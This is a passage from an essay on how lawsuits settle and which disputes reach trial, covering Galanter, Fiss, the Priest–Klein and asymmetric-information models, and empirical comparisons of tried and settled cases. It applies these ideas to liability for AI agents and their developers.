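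Suppose a company faces 200 similar claims a year, and losing one appeal would add $5,000 to the cost of settling each. The precedent would cost the company $1 million a year, so it would gain by paying several times what a claim is worth to settle with a claimant who might win that appeal. The claimant doesn't expect to sue again and has good reason to take the money.

Galanter's main example came from a later study by Macaulay of disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers, under a law that required good faith. A manufacturer could spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, to get a ruling that would guide its future conduct. It could also settle with any dealer who had strong facts. As a result, courts repeatedly ruled for the manufacturers. The US government was similarly selective, taking about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme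 Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

Galanter called the essay speculative and listed complications. Few lawsuits involve any disagreement about what the law is. An insurer's employees may take a large case to trial because settling would look bad for them, even if the company would do better to settle. Judges also have their own views about how the law should develop. *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead*, a later review of the argument, adds that repeat players sometimes need a ruling on a matter of principle and that governments may find it hard to settle a highly publicised case. The strategy also works only if the repeat player can predict which cases will go badly. Still, AI developers are well placed to use it, because many complaints about one model would raise the same legal question and most complainants would be one-shotters.

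### Fiss's case against settlement

The legal scholar Owen Fiss objected to settlement on broader grounds in *Against Settlement* (1984). He compared it to plea bargaining, because a party who cannot afford to wait for a trial may have little choice but to agree. Those who settle on behalf of a group may not have its members' consent. If the parties return years later to enforce or change the agreement, the judge has no findings about what originally happened. Fiss also thought that courts have a public task of interpreting the values in constitutions and statutes and putting them into effect. The parties to a case about racial segregation in schools might settle on terms that leave the injustice in place.

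Mnookin and Kornhauser's analysis supports Fiss's first point, since they expected a worse deal for the party less able to bear the costs and risks of a trial. They still favoured settlement for most divorces because it is cheaper and less painful than a trial, and because the couple know better than a judge what they each want. Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer replied to Fiss in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that people often find justice by repairing relationships in their own communities, without a ruling from the state. In *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995), Carrie Menkel-Meadow defended settlement in some cases, partly because the parties can agree on solutions that a court could not order.

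Much of this disagreement depends on the kind of case. Fiss was thinking mainly of lawsuits with wide public importance, and the replies are most convincing for disputes that concern only the parties. A settlement's effect on a legal standard also depends on whether courts have already answered the question. Courts have ruled on so many rear-end collisions that the public loses little when one more case settles. If no court has decided how carefully an AI agent must check a payee's identity before it sends a user's money, settling the first such case leaves other developers and users without an answer.

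Private settlements can sometimes guide people who were not part of them. Galanter had heard that settlements in car injury cases had some value as precedent because lawyers shared information about them. Developers and claimants' lawyers could do the same with AI settlements, but they would have to share the facts and the reasoning as well as the amounts.

### What AI systems and their developers have

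In these studies, people outside court relied on shared norms, fear of liability, professional advice and insurers. AI systems and their developers have some of each.

A language model learns much about human norms from its training data, and could probably describe what a good neighbour does about a stray cow. But ranchers also kept to their norms because they had to go on living among the people they might wrong. An AI agent that wastes a stranger's time will usually never deal with that person again. Its developer has a reputation to protect, and business customers can test a model and change supplier, much as Macaulay's purchasing agents could. These pressures protect customers better than outsiders, such as the owner of a website that an agent overloads. There are also few settled norms for new kinds of conduct, such as how often an agent should check with its user before acting. People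 have had only a few years to agree on these, whereas ranchers had handled cattle all their lives.

Fear of liability also affects AI agents mainly through companies. An agent has no money to lose, but its developer and the business that uses it may have to pay for the harm it causes. They can respond by changing its training, its instructions or the controls on what it may do. How strongly they respond will depend on which harms people notice. Few negligently injured hospital patients make a claim, and a developer would likewise feel little legal pressure over mistakes that users overlook, so it might even do more to prevent obvious mistakes than serious ones.

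Developers can pay for legal advice, and an AI agent can look up the law at very little cost. This weakens Mnookin and Kornhauser's complaint that people need an expert to tell them what a vague standard means for them. But the quality of legal advice depends on the cases behind it. The judges and lawyers in Shasta County applied the familiar law of negligence to a problem that a different rule governed, and a model trained largely on published decisions could make a similar mistake.

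An insurer that covers losses caused by AI agents could write its own working rules, such as requiring an agent to back up files before deleting them. These rules would be easier to follow and check than a general duty of care. But adjusters had decades of similar collisions to work from, while insurers have a much shorter record of losses from AI agents, whose work is more varied and whose underlying models change often. An insurer also writes its rules partly to limit what it pays, so those rules lack the public legitimacy that Kolt and colleagues value in law.

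### Human conduct is rarely judged either

A defender of legal standards can reply that people also have few court rulings to guide them. Juries judge very few negligent hospital injuries and almost no ordinary driving, yet doctors and drivers still have a fair idea of what reasonable care requires. Perhaps AI systems can manage with so few rulings too.

The field studies are good evidence that a standard can be useful without frequent rulings, but less convincing evidence that the legal standard governs conduct that no court sees. Shasta County's ranchers got along well under a norm that conflicted with the law in most of the county, and the businessmen Macaulay studied cancelled orders that the law required them to honour. Hospital staff in New York fell short of reasonable care far more often than patients complained.

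People also have a lot in common, which helps them apply a standard without a court. Jurors who have driven in fog can imagine what a driver could see, and doctors know roughly what their colleagues would do because they trained in similar ways. We have long experience of how people behave, so when someone is careful in small matters, we can reasonably trust them with larger ones. That inference is less safe for an AI model, which may do one task expertly and fail at another that looks almost the same to us.

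Copies of one model resemble each other far more closely than people do. If a model has a careless habit, many of its copies may repeat it, and the harm can spread quickly. But a single ruling on that habit would apply to a huge number of acts, and the developer could correct all the copies it controls with one update. A court can't change every driver's habits that way. A shortage of rulings therefore matters less for something a model does the same way millions of times than for the varied tasks of a general-purpose agent.

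The shortage of court rulings also matters less where an AI system does familiar human work. A developer whose agent keeps accounts can find out how careful bookkeepers check their figures and use that as evidence of reasonable care, even if no court has ruled on the point. A court could still reject the custom, as Learned Hand did in the tug case. But a developer whose agents do something no person has done, such as negotiating with thousands of other agents at once, has no human custom to consult.

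## Models of which disputes go to trial

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the few disputes that reach trial are not a fair sample of the rest, because people don't settle at random. Two sides who agree about who would win can save money by settling, so most trials should come from disputes in which the sides disagree. Other scholars have since built rival models, which often imply that a different set of disputes reaches trial.

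The choice of model affects what anyone can learn from decided cases. If courts mostly judge borderline conduct, a few rulings may show fairly precisely where the decision threshold lies, but if they mostly judge clearly acceptable conduct, even many rulings may not.

### The Priest–Klein model

Priest and Klein represent the conduct in each dispute as a point on a line. In a negligence case, a point further to the right means less care. They assume that the court makes no mistakes, so the plaintiff always wins if the conduct lies to the right of the decision threshold and always loses if it lies to the left. Both sides know where the threshold is, but neither knows exactly how careful the defendant was. Each side estimates this with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero.

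| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *y* | The defendant's actual conduct, as a point on the line |
| *T* | The decision threshold |
| *y_p*, *y_d* | The plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of *y* |
| σ | The standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their typical size |
| *P_p*, *P_d* | The plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff would win at trial |
| *J* | The damages the defendant would have to pay |
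| *C* | The two sides' combined costs of a trial |
| *S* | The two sides' combined costs of reaching a settlement |

Each side first turns its estimate of the conduct into a probability that the plaintiff will win. For the plaintiff, *P_p* = Φ((*y_p* − *T*)/σ), where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. A plaintiff whose estimate falls on the threshold sees a 50% chance of winning. If the estimate is one standard deviation above the threshold, the chance is 84%. The defendant calculates *P_d* from *y_d* in the same way.

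The two sides then decide whether to settle. If they agree about the plaintiff's chances, settling saves them *C* − *S* in total, and some payment will leave both better off than a trial. If the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant, the plaintiff expects to gain more from the verdict than the defendant expects to lose, and the difference is (*P_p* − *P_d*) × *J*. They go to trial when this difference is larger than the saving, which gives the condition

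*P_p* − *P_d* > (*C* − *S*)/*J*.

The cyclist hit in the fog has losses of $100,000. A trial costs each side $15,000 and settling costs nothing, so (*C* − *S*)/*J* is 0.3. The case goes to trial only if the cyclist's estimate of the chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points above the insurer's estimate of that chance. They therefore always settle if the cyclist's estimate is lower than the insurer's. If the cyclist sees a 70% chance of winning and the insurer sees a 30% chance, the cyclist will accept no less than $55,000 and the insurer will pay no more than $45,000, so they can't agree on a settlement.

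### Why close cases reach trial

A given disagreement about the defendant's conduct matters much more near the threshold than far from it. Klerman and Lee illustrate this with two cases in which the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation to the left of the plaintiff's. In the first, the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the threshold, so the plaintiff puts the chance of a plaintiff win at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 points. In the second, the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations to the left of the threshold, so the plaintiff puts the chance at about 2% and the defendant puts it at 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points. With the cyclist's figures, the two sides would go to trial in the first case and settle the second.

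The same figures give the chance of a trial for conduct at any distance from the threshold, on either side of it.

| Distance from the threshold, in standard deviations | Chance of a trial |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.6% |

Even the closest cases usually settle, because a trial requires the plaintiff to be much more optimistic than the defendant. But a case on the threshold is about 40 times as likely to reach trial as one three standard deviations away. Rulings selected this way would help locate the threshold, though they would be a poor guide to how often people are careless, because they would include almost no very careful or very careless conduct.

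### What the model implies about win rates

Priest and Klein relied on graphs and simulations, and for decades it was unclear which of their claims followed from the model. In *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, Lee and Klerman (2016) separated the claims and supplied proofs. They left out the claim that nothing about the law can be inferred from win rates, because they had already rejected it in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee 2014).

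| Hypothesis | Claim | Is it true in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Tried disputes are not a random sample of all disputes | Yes |
| 50% limit | As both sides' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiff win rate approaches 50% | Yes, if both sides have the same amount at stake |
| 50% bias | The plaintiff win rate is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | Only sometimes, unless the estimates are very accurate |
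| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Yes, as the estimates become very accurate |
| No inference | The plaintiff win rate reveals nothing about the law or the judges | Generally not |

The proofs place only mild conditions on the distribution of disputes along the line. It must be bounded everywhere, but it needs to be continuous and greater than zero only at the threshold. The results also hold for some errors that are not normally distributed, and whether or not the two sides know how disputes are distributed. But Lee and Klerman keep Priest and Klein's assumption that people always settle when some payment would suit both sides, although real negotiators sometimes hold out for more and end up in court.

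The 50% limit depends on symmetry. Let *z* be the distance of the conduct from the threshold *T* in standard deviations (σ), Π(*z*) the chance of a trial at that distance, and *g* the density of disputes along the line. The number of trials at each distance is proportional to Π(*z*) × *g*(*T* + σ*z*). As σ shrinks, all the tried cases cluster around *T*, where *g* is nearly the same on both sides. Since Π is also the same on both sides, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%. This holds whether the standard is strict or lenient, and whether most defendants are careful or careless.

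The distribution of disputes does matter when estimates are less accurate. The table applies the chances of trial given above to two invented sets of 10,000 disputes.

| Defendant's conduct | Disputes, set A | Trials, set A | Disputes, set B | Trials, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, three standard deviations from the threshold | 6,000 | 36 | 3,400 | 20 |
| Careful, one standard deviation | 2,000 | 340 | 1,000 | 170 |
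| Careless, one standard deviation | 1,500 | 255 | 100 | 17 |
| Careless, three standard deviations | 500 | 3 | 5,500 | 33 |
| **Plaintiff win rate** | **20% if all were tried** | **41%** | **56% if all were tried** | **21%** |

In set A, selection moves the win rate towards 50%, as Priest and Klein expected. In set B, it moves the win rate away from 50%, because most of the careless defendants were so careless that they settled. Lee and Klerman proved that, in their version closest to the original model, the bias towards 50% holds if the distribution is symmetric and "log-concave", as a normal distribution is. Set B, which has two separate peaks, is neither symmetric nor log-concave.

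Unequal stakes also affect the win rate. Suppose the cyclist sues a delivery company, which would lose $100,000 in damages and another $100,000 in business if a jury found it negligent. Even a cyclist certain of victory would accept $85,000, and the company would now rather pay that than risk a trial if it thinks the cyclist has at least a 35% chance of winning. The company therefore goes to trial only when it is fairly confident, and it wins most of the time. Galanter's repeat players, who care about future cases as well as the present one, are in a similar position. A patent owner suing an infringer may have more at stake than the defendant, because losing the patent would end its claims against other infringers too.

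### When one side knows more

In the Priest–Klein model, both sides are equally well informed, and neither learns anything from how the other bargains. But a driver usually knows more than a cyclist about how fast the car was going, and an offer to settle can reveal some of what the person making it knows. Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, showed how unequal information can prevent a settlement. In this model, the defendant knows their own chance of losing, while the plaintiff knows only how that chance varies among defendants. The plaintiff makes a single demand, which the defendant can accept or refuse. Economists call this a screening model because the demand sorts defendants by what they know.

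Suppose that half of the drivers who hit cyclists were careless and have an 80% chance of losing at trial, while the other half were careful and have a 20% chance. Losses are again $100,000 and a trial costs each side $15,000. A careless driver will pay up to $95,000 to avoid a trial ($80,000 plus $15,000 in costs) and a careful driver up to $35,000. The only demands worth considering are therefore $35,000, which every driver would accept, and $95,000, which only careless drivers would accept.

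| Cyclist's demand | Careless drivers | Careful drivers | Cyclist's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | Pay | Pay | $35,000 |
| $95,000 | Pay | Refuse, and the cyclist nets $5,000 from a trial on average | $50,000 |

The cyclist does better by demanding $95,000 than by demanding $35,000. All the careless drivers settle and all the careful ones go to trial, where plaintiffs win 20% of the time. If every case had gone to trial, plaintiffs would have won 50% of the time. If more than two thirds of drivers were careful, cyclists would do better to demand $35,000, and every case would settle.

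The result reverses if the plaintiff is better informed. Suppose the cyclist knows whether the chance of winning is 80% or 20%, and the insurer makes the offer. The insurer does best by offering $5,000, which only cyclists with weak claims accept. The strong cases then go to trial, and plaintiffs win 80% of them. In both versions, the tried cases favour the better-informed side and include extreme cases as well as close ones.

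In another kind of model, which Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde published in 1986, the informed side makes the offer. A low offer signals that the driver has a strong defence, but a careless driver can bluff by making the same offer. Cyclists deter bluffing by refusing low offers more often than high ones. Drivers with stronger defences therefore go to trial more often, although no sharp cutoff separates the cases that settle from those that don't. Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018) note in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* that the original model concerned uncertainty about the size of the damages, and that Klerman and Lee later adapted it to uncertainty about who would win.

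*An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation* (Hylton 2000) starts at an earlier stage, with the decision whether to take care. In the model, defendants know whether they were careful but plaintiffs do not, and courts sometimes make mistakes. Suppose that courts reach the wrong verdict in one case in ten, whether or not the driver was careful, and that half of 1,000 drivers who injured a cyclist were careless. With the same losses and costs as before, Hylton's formulas give the following results.

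| | Careless drivers | Careful drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 500 | 500 |
| Pay a settlement of $75,000 | 467 | 0 |
| Offer nothing | 33 | 500 |
| Go to trial after offering nothing | 24 | 357 |
| Lose at trial | 21 | 36 |

A cyclist who is offered nothing cannot tell whether the driver was careless. Every careless driver would offer nothing if cyclists always gave up, but none would if cyclists always went to trial, and then a trial would no longer be worth its cost. Cyclists therefore go to trial about 71% of the time, and they win only 57 of the 381 trials, or 15%.

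Of those 57 verdicts against drivers, 36 are wrong. The courts are right nine times in ten, but so few careless drivers reach trial that mistakes about careful drivers make up most of the findings of negligence. A model trained on these verdicts would learn what counts as careless largely from errors. Hylton makes a related point about judging the legal system by its verdicts: a system that deters carelessness well can still produce many false findings of liability, because most of the people it correctly holds responsible settle before trial.

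Hylton found that plaintiffs will generally win fewer than half of trials when defendants have better information, unless the stakes are low and most defendants broke the standard. No disputes reach trial if every potential defendant complies, or if none does, so a lack of trials does not show whether potential defendants are complying.

A company that runs an AI agent will often be the better-informed side because it holds the records of what the agent did. In the United States, a plaintiff can usually demand these records before trial, which would narrow the information gap. Where the gap remains, these models suggest that the company will settle the cases in which its agent behaved badly, and that courts will mostly judge agents that behaved acceptably.

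### Any win rate is possible

The 20% win rate in the screening example came from the figure chosen for careful drivers. Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, used this kind of model to prove that the plaintiff win rate at trial can take any value, and that the win rate plaintiffs would have had in the settled cases can take any other value. In the example, plaintiffs would have won 80% of the settled cases. A researcher who sees only the trials cannot work out that rate from the win rate at trial.

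Shavell attributed the 50% tendency in the Priest–Klein model to the accuracy and symmetry of the two sides' beliefs. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, showed that these are not enough to produce it. Suppose both sides correctly predict the outcome of 98% of disputes. In another 1%, the plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 90% and the defendant puts it at 10%, and in the last 1% these beliefs are reversed. Only the disputes in which both sides are optimistic go to trial. If the defendant's belief tends to be nearer the truth in those cases, plaintiffs might win 30% of them. The win rate stays at 30% even if such disagreements become a thousand times rarer, so that the two sides are almost always right.

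Gelbach's example does not contradict Lee and Klerman's proof. In the Priest–Klein model, both sides' errors follow the same bell curve, so a plaintiff's mistake is as likely as a defendant's to cause a trial over a close case. In Gelbach's example, the mistaken party is usually an optimistic plaintiff. The 50% prediction requires the two sides' mistakes to be balanced, but they need not be, and nobody can check whether they are from trial results alone.

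### When both sides know something

In most disputes each side has some relevant information, and much of it overlaps. Klerman and colleagues give the example of a crash on a road with a 30 mph limit, where each side can estimate the car's speed to within about 5 mph. If the car was doing 50, the driver might think it was doing 45 and the victim 55, but both can see that the driver broke the limit, so they settle. If the car was doing 30, the driver might think it was doing 25 and the victim 35, so each expects to win.

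They added a more realistic account of bargaining to this, in which one side makes a final offer and the other learns something from it. Close cases were still the most likely to go to trial, but the win rate could be far from 50%, because the side making the offer can settle nearly all the cases it would probably lose. If the plaintiff makes the offer, the cases that go to trial are mostly ones the plaintiff is likely, but not very likely, to win. A high win rate for plaintiffs may then mean only that the tried cases lie slightly to one side of the threshold.

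Klerman and colleagues also considered sealed offers. Each side gives a figure to a third party, and if the defendant's figure is at least as high as the plaintiff's, the case settles halfway between them. When both sides face the same costs and bargain equally hard, close cases again go to trial, and under some assumptions plaintiffs win half of them. When one side bargains harder, the win rate can be far from 50%.

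A 50% win rate for plaintiffs does not show that the tried cases were close. In a model by Daniel Friedman and Donald Wittman, the two sides have independent information and make sealed settlement offers. If trials are cheap, extreme cases are more likely than close ones to go to trial. When the model is adapted to liability disputes, plaintiffs still win half the trials, because the cases they are almost certain to win balance those they are almost certain to lose.

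Nearly all of these models imply that tried cases are an unrepresentative sample. In their 2025 review, Klerman and Lee knew of only one model without selection. The direction of the skew varies between models. It depends mainly on what each side knows, and to some extent on who makes the settlement offers and how much a trial costs. To correct for selection, researchers therefore have to find out how the two sides' information compares in the kind of dispute they are studying, or compare tried and settled cases directly, rather than simply assume that courts see the close cases.

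### What win rates can still reveal

Priest and Klein concluded that the plaintiff win rate would stay roughly the same after a change in the law. People would adjust their settlements to the new threshold, and the cases that reached trial would again be close. This reasoning works only near the limit where both sides predict trials very accurately and almost every case settles. Priest and Klein believed that American courts were near this limit because only about 1% of cases went to trial and they assumed the rest settled. Eisenberg and Lanvers later found that the settlement rate is closer to two thirds. Klerman and Lee add that if there are any trials to study, the limit has not been reached.

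Away from the limit, selection removes only part of the effect of a change in the law on the plaintiff win rate. Klerman and Lee showed in 2014 that the win rate rises when the legal standard becomes sufficiently more favourable to plaintiffs, under a wide range of plausible assumptions and in both the asymmetric-information models and the Priest–Klein model. They calculated that the rise would be large enough to detect in samples of reasonable size. A change in the amount of damages has no such predictable effect on the win rate.

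Gelbach thinks this is too optimistic, because changes in the law also change which cases settle. The next table extends the screening example to 1,200 drivers with three different chances of losing, and shows two possible effects of a law that makes it easier for cyclists to win.

| | Old law | New law, version 1 | New law, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers with a 20% chance of losing | 400 | 100 | 100 |
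| Drivers with a 40% chance | 400 | 400 | 700 |
| Drivers with an 80% chance | 400 | 700 | 400 |
| Cyclists' best demand | $95,000 | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Number of trials | 800 | 500 | 100 |
| Plaintiff win rate if all were tried | 47% | 62% | 52% |
| Plaintiff win rate at trial | 30% | 36% | 20% |

In version 1, the win rate at trial rises with the cyclists' real chances of winning, as Klerman and Lee would expect. In version 2, their real chances also improve, but the win rate at trial falls by a third. This is because enough drivers now have a 40% chance of losing that cyclists do better to lower their demand and settle with them, so only the drivers with the strongest defences go to trial.

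Klerman and Lee's proof for screening models rules out version 2 by assuming that the new law increases the number of drivers proportionally more in groups with weaker defences. Gelbach objects that this comes close to assuming that selection does no harm. Klerman and Lee's result for the Priest–Klein model assumes that disputes have a log-concave distribution, and Gelbach points out that a distribution almost indistinguishable from the normal one can fail to be log-concave. This second objection is weaker than it may seem, because log-concavity is sufficient for the result but not necessary, and a tiny departure from it need not reverse the direction of the change. The screening example is more troubling, since a researcher who looked only at verdicts would conclude that the law had moved against plaintiffs. The fall from 800 trials to 100 would be a sign that different cases were now reaching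 court.

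## Comparisons of tried and settled disputes

The models make different predictions about which disputes reach trial, and researchers cannot tell from court statistics which model is right, because settled cases have no verdict. To measure selection directly, they need some other judgment of the settled cases, and they have found very few sources of such judgments.

### The merits of settled cases

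Insurers keep a file on every malpractice claim, however it ends. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had doctors review 1,452 of these files. The estimate that about 40% of claims were groundless comes from this sample. Reviewers spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file, then scored the evidence that a medical error had harmed the patient from 1 (little or none) to 6 (virtually certain). The researchers counted a score of 4 or more as an error. By this test, 889 of the 1,404 scored claims involving an injury were due to error.

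Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, used the same files to study which claims ended in the wrong result. Of the claims involving an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. The rest ended out of court, some with a settlement and some with no payment to the claimant. The counts published in 2006 make it possible to separate the paid claims from the unpaid ones.

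| How the claim ended | Claims | Share involving an error |
|---|---|---|
| Payment without a trial | 748 | 82% |
| Trial | 208 | 44% |
| Neither trial nor payment | 448 | 41% |

Settled claims were nearly twice as likely as tried ones to involve an error. The tried claims were more like those that ended without payment. Screening models predict something like this when defendants are better informed. Studdert and colleagues suggest that patients and their lawyers often cannot tell what happened during treatment until after they file a claim.

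The reviewers rated only 85 of the 515 claims without an error as close. Juries heard 117 of the 515, so even if all 85 close claims went to trial, at least 32 of those 117 were fairly clear.

Juries found for the patient in 39 of the 91 tried claims that involved an error and in 11 of the 117 that did not, or 24% of all tried claims. If juries had heard all 1,404 claims and found for the patient at the same rate in each group, patients would have won about 31%. The effect of selection was probably larger than this, because insurers had the most reason to settle the clearest errors, and juries would have seen more of those if every claim had gone to trial.

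The reviewers knew how each claim had ended, which could have biased their scores, although the researchers told them to ignore it. Juries usually found for the doctor, while most claims resolved out of court led to a payment. A reviewer swayed by the result would therefore have found fewer errors in the tried claims even if errors were equally common in both groups. But for this bias to explain the whole difference, the reviewers would have had to miss an error in about 48 of the 117 tried claims they called error-free, assuming they judged the rest correctly. When a second doctor checked a tenth of the files, agreement on error was moderate (a kappa score of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between tried and settled claims rather than create one.

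No modern court gives verdicts in settled cases, but thirteenth-century English juries did. *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* (Klerman 2012) studies private prosecutions. The victim of a crime or a relative brought these cases and could settle them for payment. After 1239, judges often sent the accused to trial despite a settlement. The judges didn't need the prosecutor's help, because the jurors were local men who were supposed to know the facts already and heard little or no evidence in court.

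In one case from 1247, John son of Benedict accused Ivo Quarel and others of wounding and imprisoning him. By the time the royal judges reached Bedfordshire, the two sides had settled and John no longer wanted to prosecute. The jurors reported the settlement. They also reported that after John caught Ivo fishing without permission, Ivo struck him with a hatchet, carried him off by boat and framed him as a thief. Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, or about $40,000 in 2011 money.

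Klerman had both a verdict and a clear record of how the prosecution ended for 240 cases between 1239 and 1263.

| How the prosecution ended | Cases | Guilty as charged | Partly guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 60 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Went to trial without settling | 123 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| Dropped | 57 | 21% | 5% | 74% |

Defendants who settled were thus guilty as charged more than twice as often as those who went to trial without settling. The 2025 review by Klerman and Lee swaps these two percentages, giving 82% for the litigated cases. This must be a mistake, because the review later cites the same study as an example of a low win rate for plaintiffs at trial, which fits only the original figures.

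Clerks recorded no verdict in 68 of the 128 medieval cases known to have settled. If all 68 defendants were innocent, only 38% of the settling defendants were guilty as charged, almost the same share as at trial. Klerman thinks this unlikely, since clerks recorded verdicts in 57 of the 58 dropped cases, and most of those defendants were innocent. More plausibly, judges sometimes didn't ask for a verdict when they were already going to fine the defendant for settling.

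Jurors might also have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman replies that this would be rational only if guilty defendants did settle more often. The reply isn't decisive, because jurors can hold irrational beliefs, but historians would generally have expected jurors to err the other way, by protecting defendants from the king's judges.

Partial verdicts, such as a jury's finding that a man accused of maiming had committed only simple battery, were almost four times as common in the cases that didn't settle. This gives some support to Priest and Klein's view that uncertain cases go to trial. Disagreement over how serious an offence was may have made settlement harder, even when both sides knew that the accused had done something wrong.

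### Settlement amounts

The main contrary evidence comes from New York. Lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx who work for a share of what their client recovers must tell the court how each case ended and for how much. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) analyses, with permission, nearly 293,000 of these confidential statements from 2004 to 2013. About 84% of the cases settled, clients abandoned 13%, and courts decided 1.3%.

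The average settlement was $89,168. The average court judgment, counting a plaintiff's loss as zero, was $92,534. Plaintiffs won 29% of the decided cases, but those who won received an average award of $315,187.

In *Maybe There's No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018), Helland, Klerman and Lee multiplied each award by 29% to estimate what the claim was worth before the verdict. The resulting distribution looked much like that of the settlements. They also built a model without selection bias, in which the two sides agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning but disagree about the damages. Their errors and legal costs are proportional to the size of the claim, so a $10,000 claim is as likely to reach trial as a $1 million claim.

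Every plaintiff in that model has the same chance of winning, so it cannot describe selection based on how the defendant behaved. The New York comparison cannot detect this selection either, because the value of a claim combines the chance of winning with the damages. If the typical settled claim had a 60% chance of winning $150,000 and the typical tried claim had a 30% chance of winning $300,000, both would be worth $90,000, even though the settled claim was twice as likely to win.

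There are other reasons for caution:

- Nobody knows what the losing plaintiffs would have received, so the researchers had to assume a 29% win rate for claims of every size.
- They left out the 38,532 abandoned claims, ten times as many as the courts decided. Counting these as settlements for nothing would lower the average settlement to about $77,000. The researchers rejected this approach because the standard models don't predict many settlements for nothing, but abandonment is itself a way in which weak claims drop out before trial.
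- A few enormous awards dominate the averages. Sampling error alone could move the average judgment by about $20,000 in either direction, so its closeness to the average settlement is partly luck.
- Formal statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the two distributions were the same. The researchers attribute this mainly to settlements at round numbers such as $25,000.

Helland, Klerman and Lee also showed that more general versions of the standard models, which do include selection, can fit the same data. For example, plaintiffs might be better informed in some cases and defendants in others, so that the two effects cancel out on average. They prefer their own model because it needs fewer special assumptions. Even so, the New York figures support the conclusion that large and small claims settle at similar rates more strongly than the conclusion that courts see a fair sample of conduct.

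Tax disputes showed a different pattern. The US Tax Court keeps files on settled cases, and Lederman (1999), in *Which Cases Go to Trial?*, found that disputes over larger sums were more likely to reach trial. The basic settlement model predicts this if trial costs rise more slowly than the amount at stake. The cyclist's $100,000 claim went to trial only if the two sides' estimates differed by more than 30 percentage points. If the losses were $1 million and the combined trial costs $100,000, a difference of just over 10 points would be enough. Risk-averse people may instead settle when a great deal is at stake, so the pattern need not hold elsewhere. The Tax Court is also unusual because government lawyers take part in every case, while many taxpayers have no lawyer.

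### Inferences from trial and win rates

Most researchers have no information about the settled cases, so they test for selection indirectly. One test is whether the plaintiff win rate approaches 50% as trials become rarer, as the Priest–Klein model predicts.

In *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1993), Joel Waldfogel compared trial rates with plaintiffs' win rates across case types and judges. According to Klerman and Lee, plaintiffs won close to half of trials where about 10% of cases were tried, but their win rate was often far from 50% where trials were more common. Waldfogel then used the judges' figures to estimate the decision threshold, the difference in the two sides' stakes and their uncertainty about the outcome. The estimates implied that tried cases were unrepresentative of filed cases, and that plaintiffs had more at stake in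 contract and property cases while defendants had more at stake in tort cases, whose outcomes were the hardest to predict.

Kessler, Meites and Miller (1996) tested the effect of unequal stakes by comparing win rates in several kinds of case. Klerman and Lee report that the plaintiff win rate was 3.8 percent lower where defendants had more to lose. Priest and Klein predicted a difference in this direction, but Klerman and Lee consider the evidence weak. Researchers rarely know what a particular defendant stands to lose and usually have to guess from the type of case.

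The largest of these tests comes from Taiwan, where the courts are quite different from those the models describe. Fewer people have lawyers, the two sides have no broad right to demand each other's documents, and fewer than 25% of cases settle. In *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, Chang and Hubbard (2018) analysed about half a million observations from Taiwanese civil cases, with consistent records of the sums in dispute. Their results supported the prediction that win rates approach 50% as trials become rarer. They rejected the rival hypothesis that one side's better information pushes win rates away from 50%, and concluded "very tentatively" that excessive optimism explains trials better.

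This is surprising given the malpractice results, since a court system without broad disclosure should leave larger gaps in what each side knows. Plaintiffs may be better informed in some Taiwanese disputes and defendants in others, which would hide the effect in a study of civil cases as a whole. Chang and Hubbard limit their conclusion to models in which only one side has private information.

Neither Waldfogel nor Chang and Hubbard could check what would have happened to the settled cases at trial. Gelbach showed that a generalised Priest–Klein model can produce nearly any combination of win rates and settlement rates, and Helland, Klerman and Lee showed that the same is true of the asymmetric-information models. So even a very precise estimate of the relationship between the two rates, based on half a million cases, doesn't show what caused it.

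### How far the results carry

The malpractice files and the medieval verdicts are the best evidence of selection, because both allow a comparison of the merits of tried and settled cases. In both, the cases that went to trial were weaker for the plaintiff or prosecutor than the ones that settled.

These comparisons don't show why mostly weak cases went to trial. A doctor who loses a lawsuit may also lose a reputation, and a convicted defendant in 1250 usually paid a fine to the king, not to the prosecutor. These defendants had more at stake than their opponents, but they probably also knew more about what had happened. Either difference could have this effect, and Klerman found that the medieval data fitted both explanations.

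The direction could therefore differ between fields of law. If Waldfogel is right that plaintiffs have more at stake in contract and property cases, courts in those fields may see unusually strong claims. Even within a field, results may not fully carry over. The malpractice sample overrepresented teaching hospitals and severe injuries, and none of the medieval homicide cases had settled, so Klerman could not compare settled and tried homicides.

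### Decided cases as a sample of conduct

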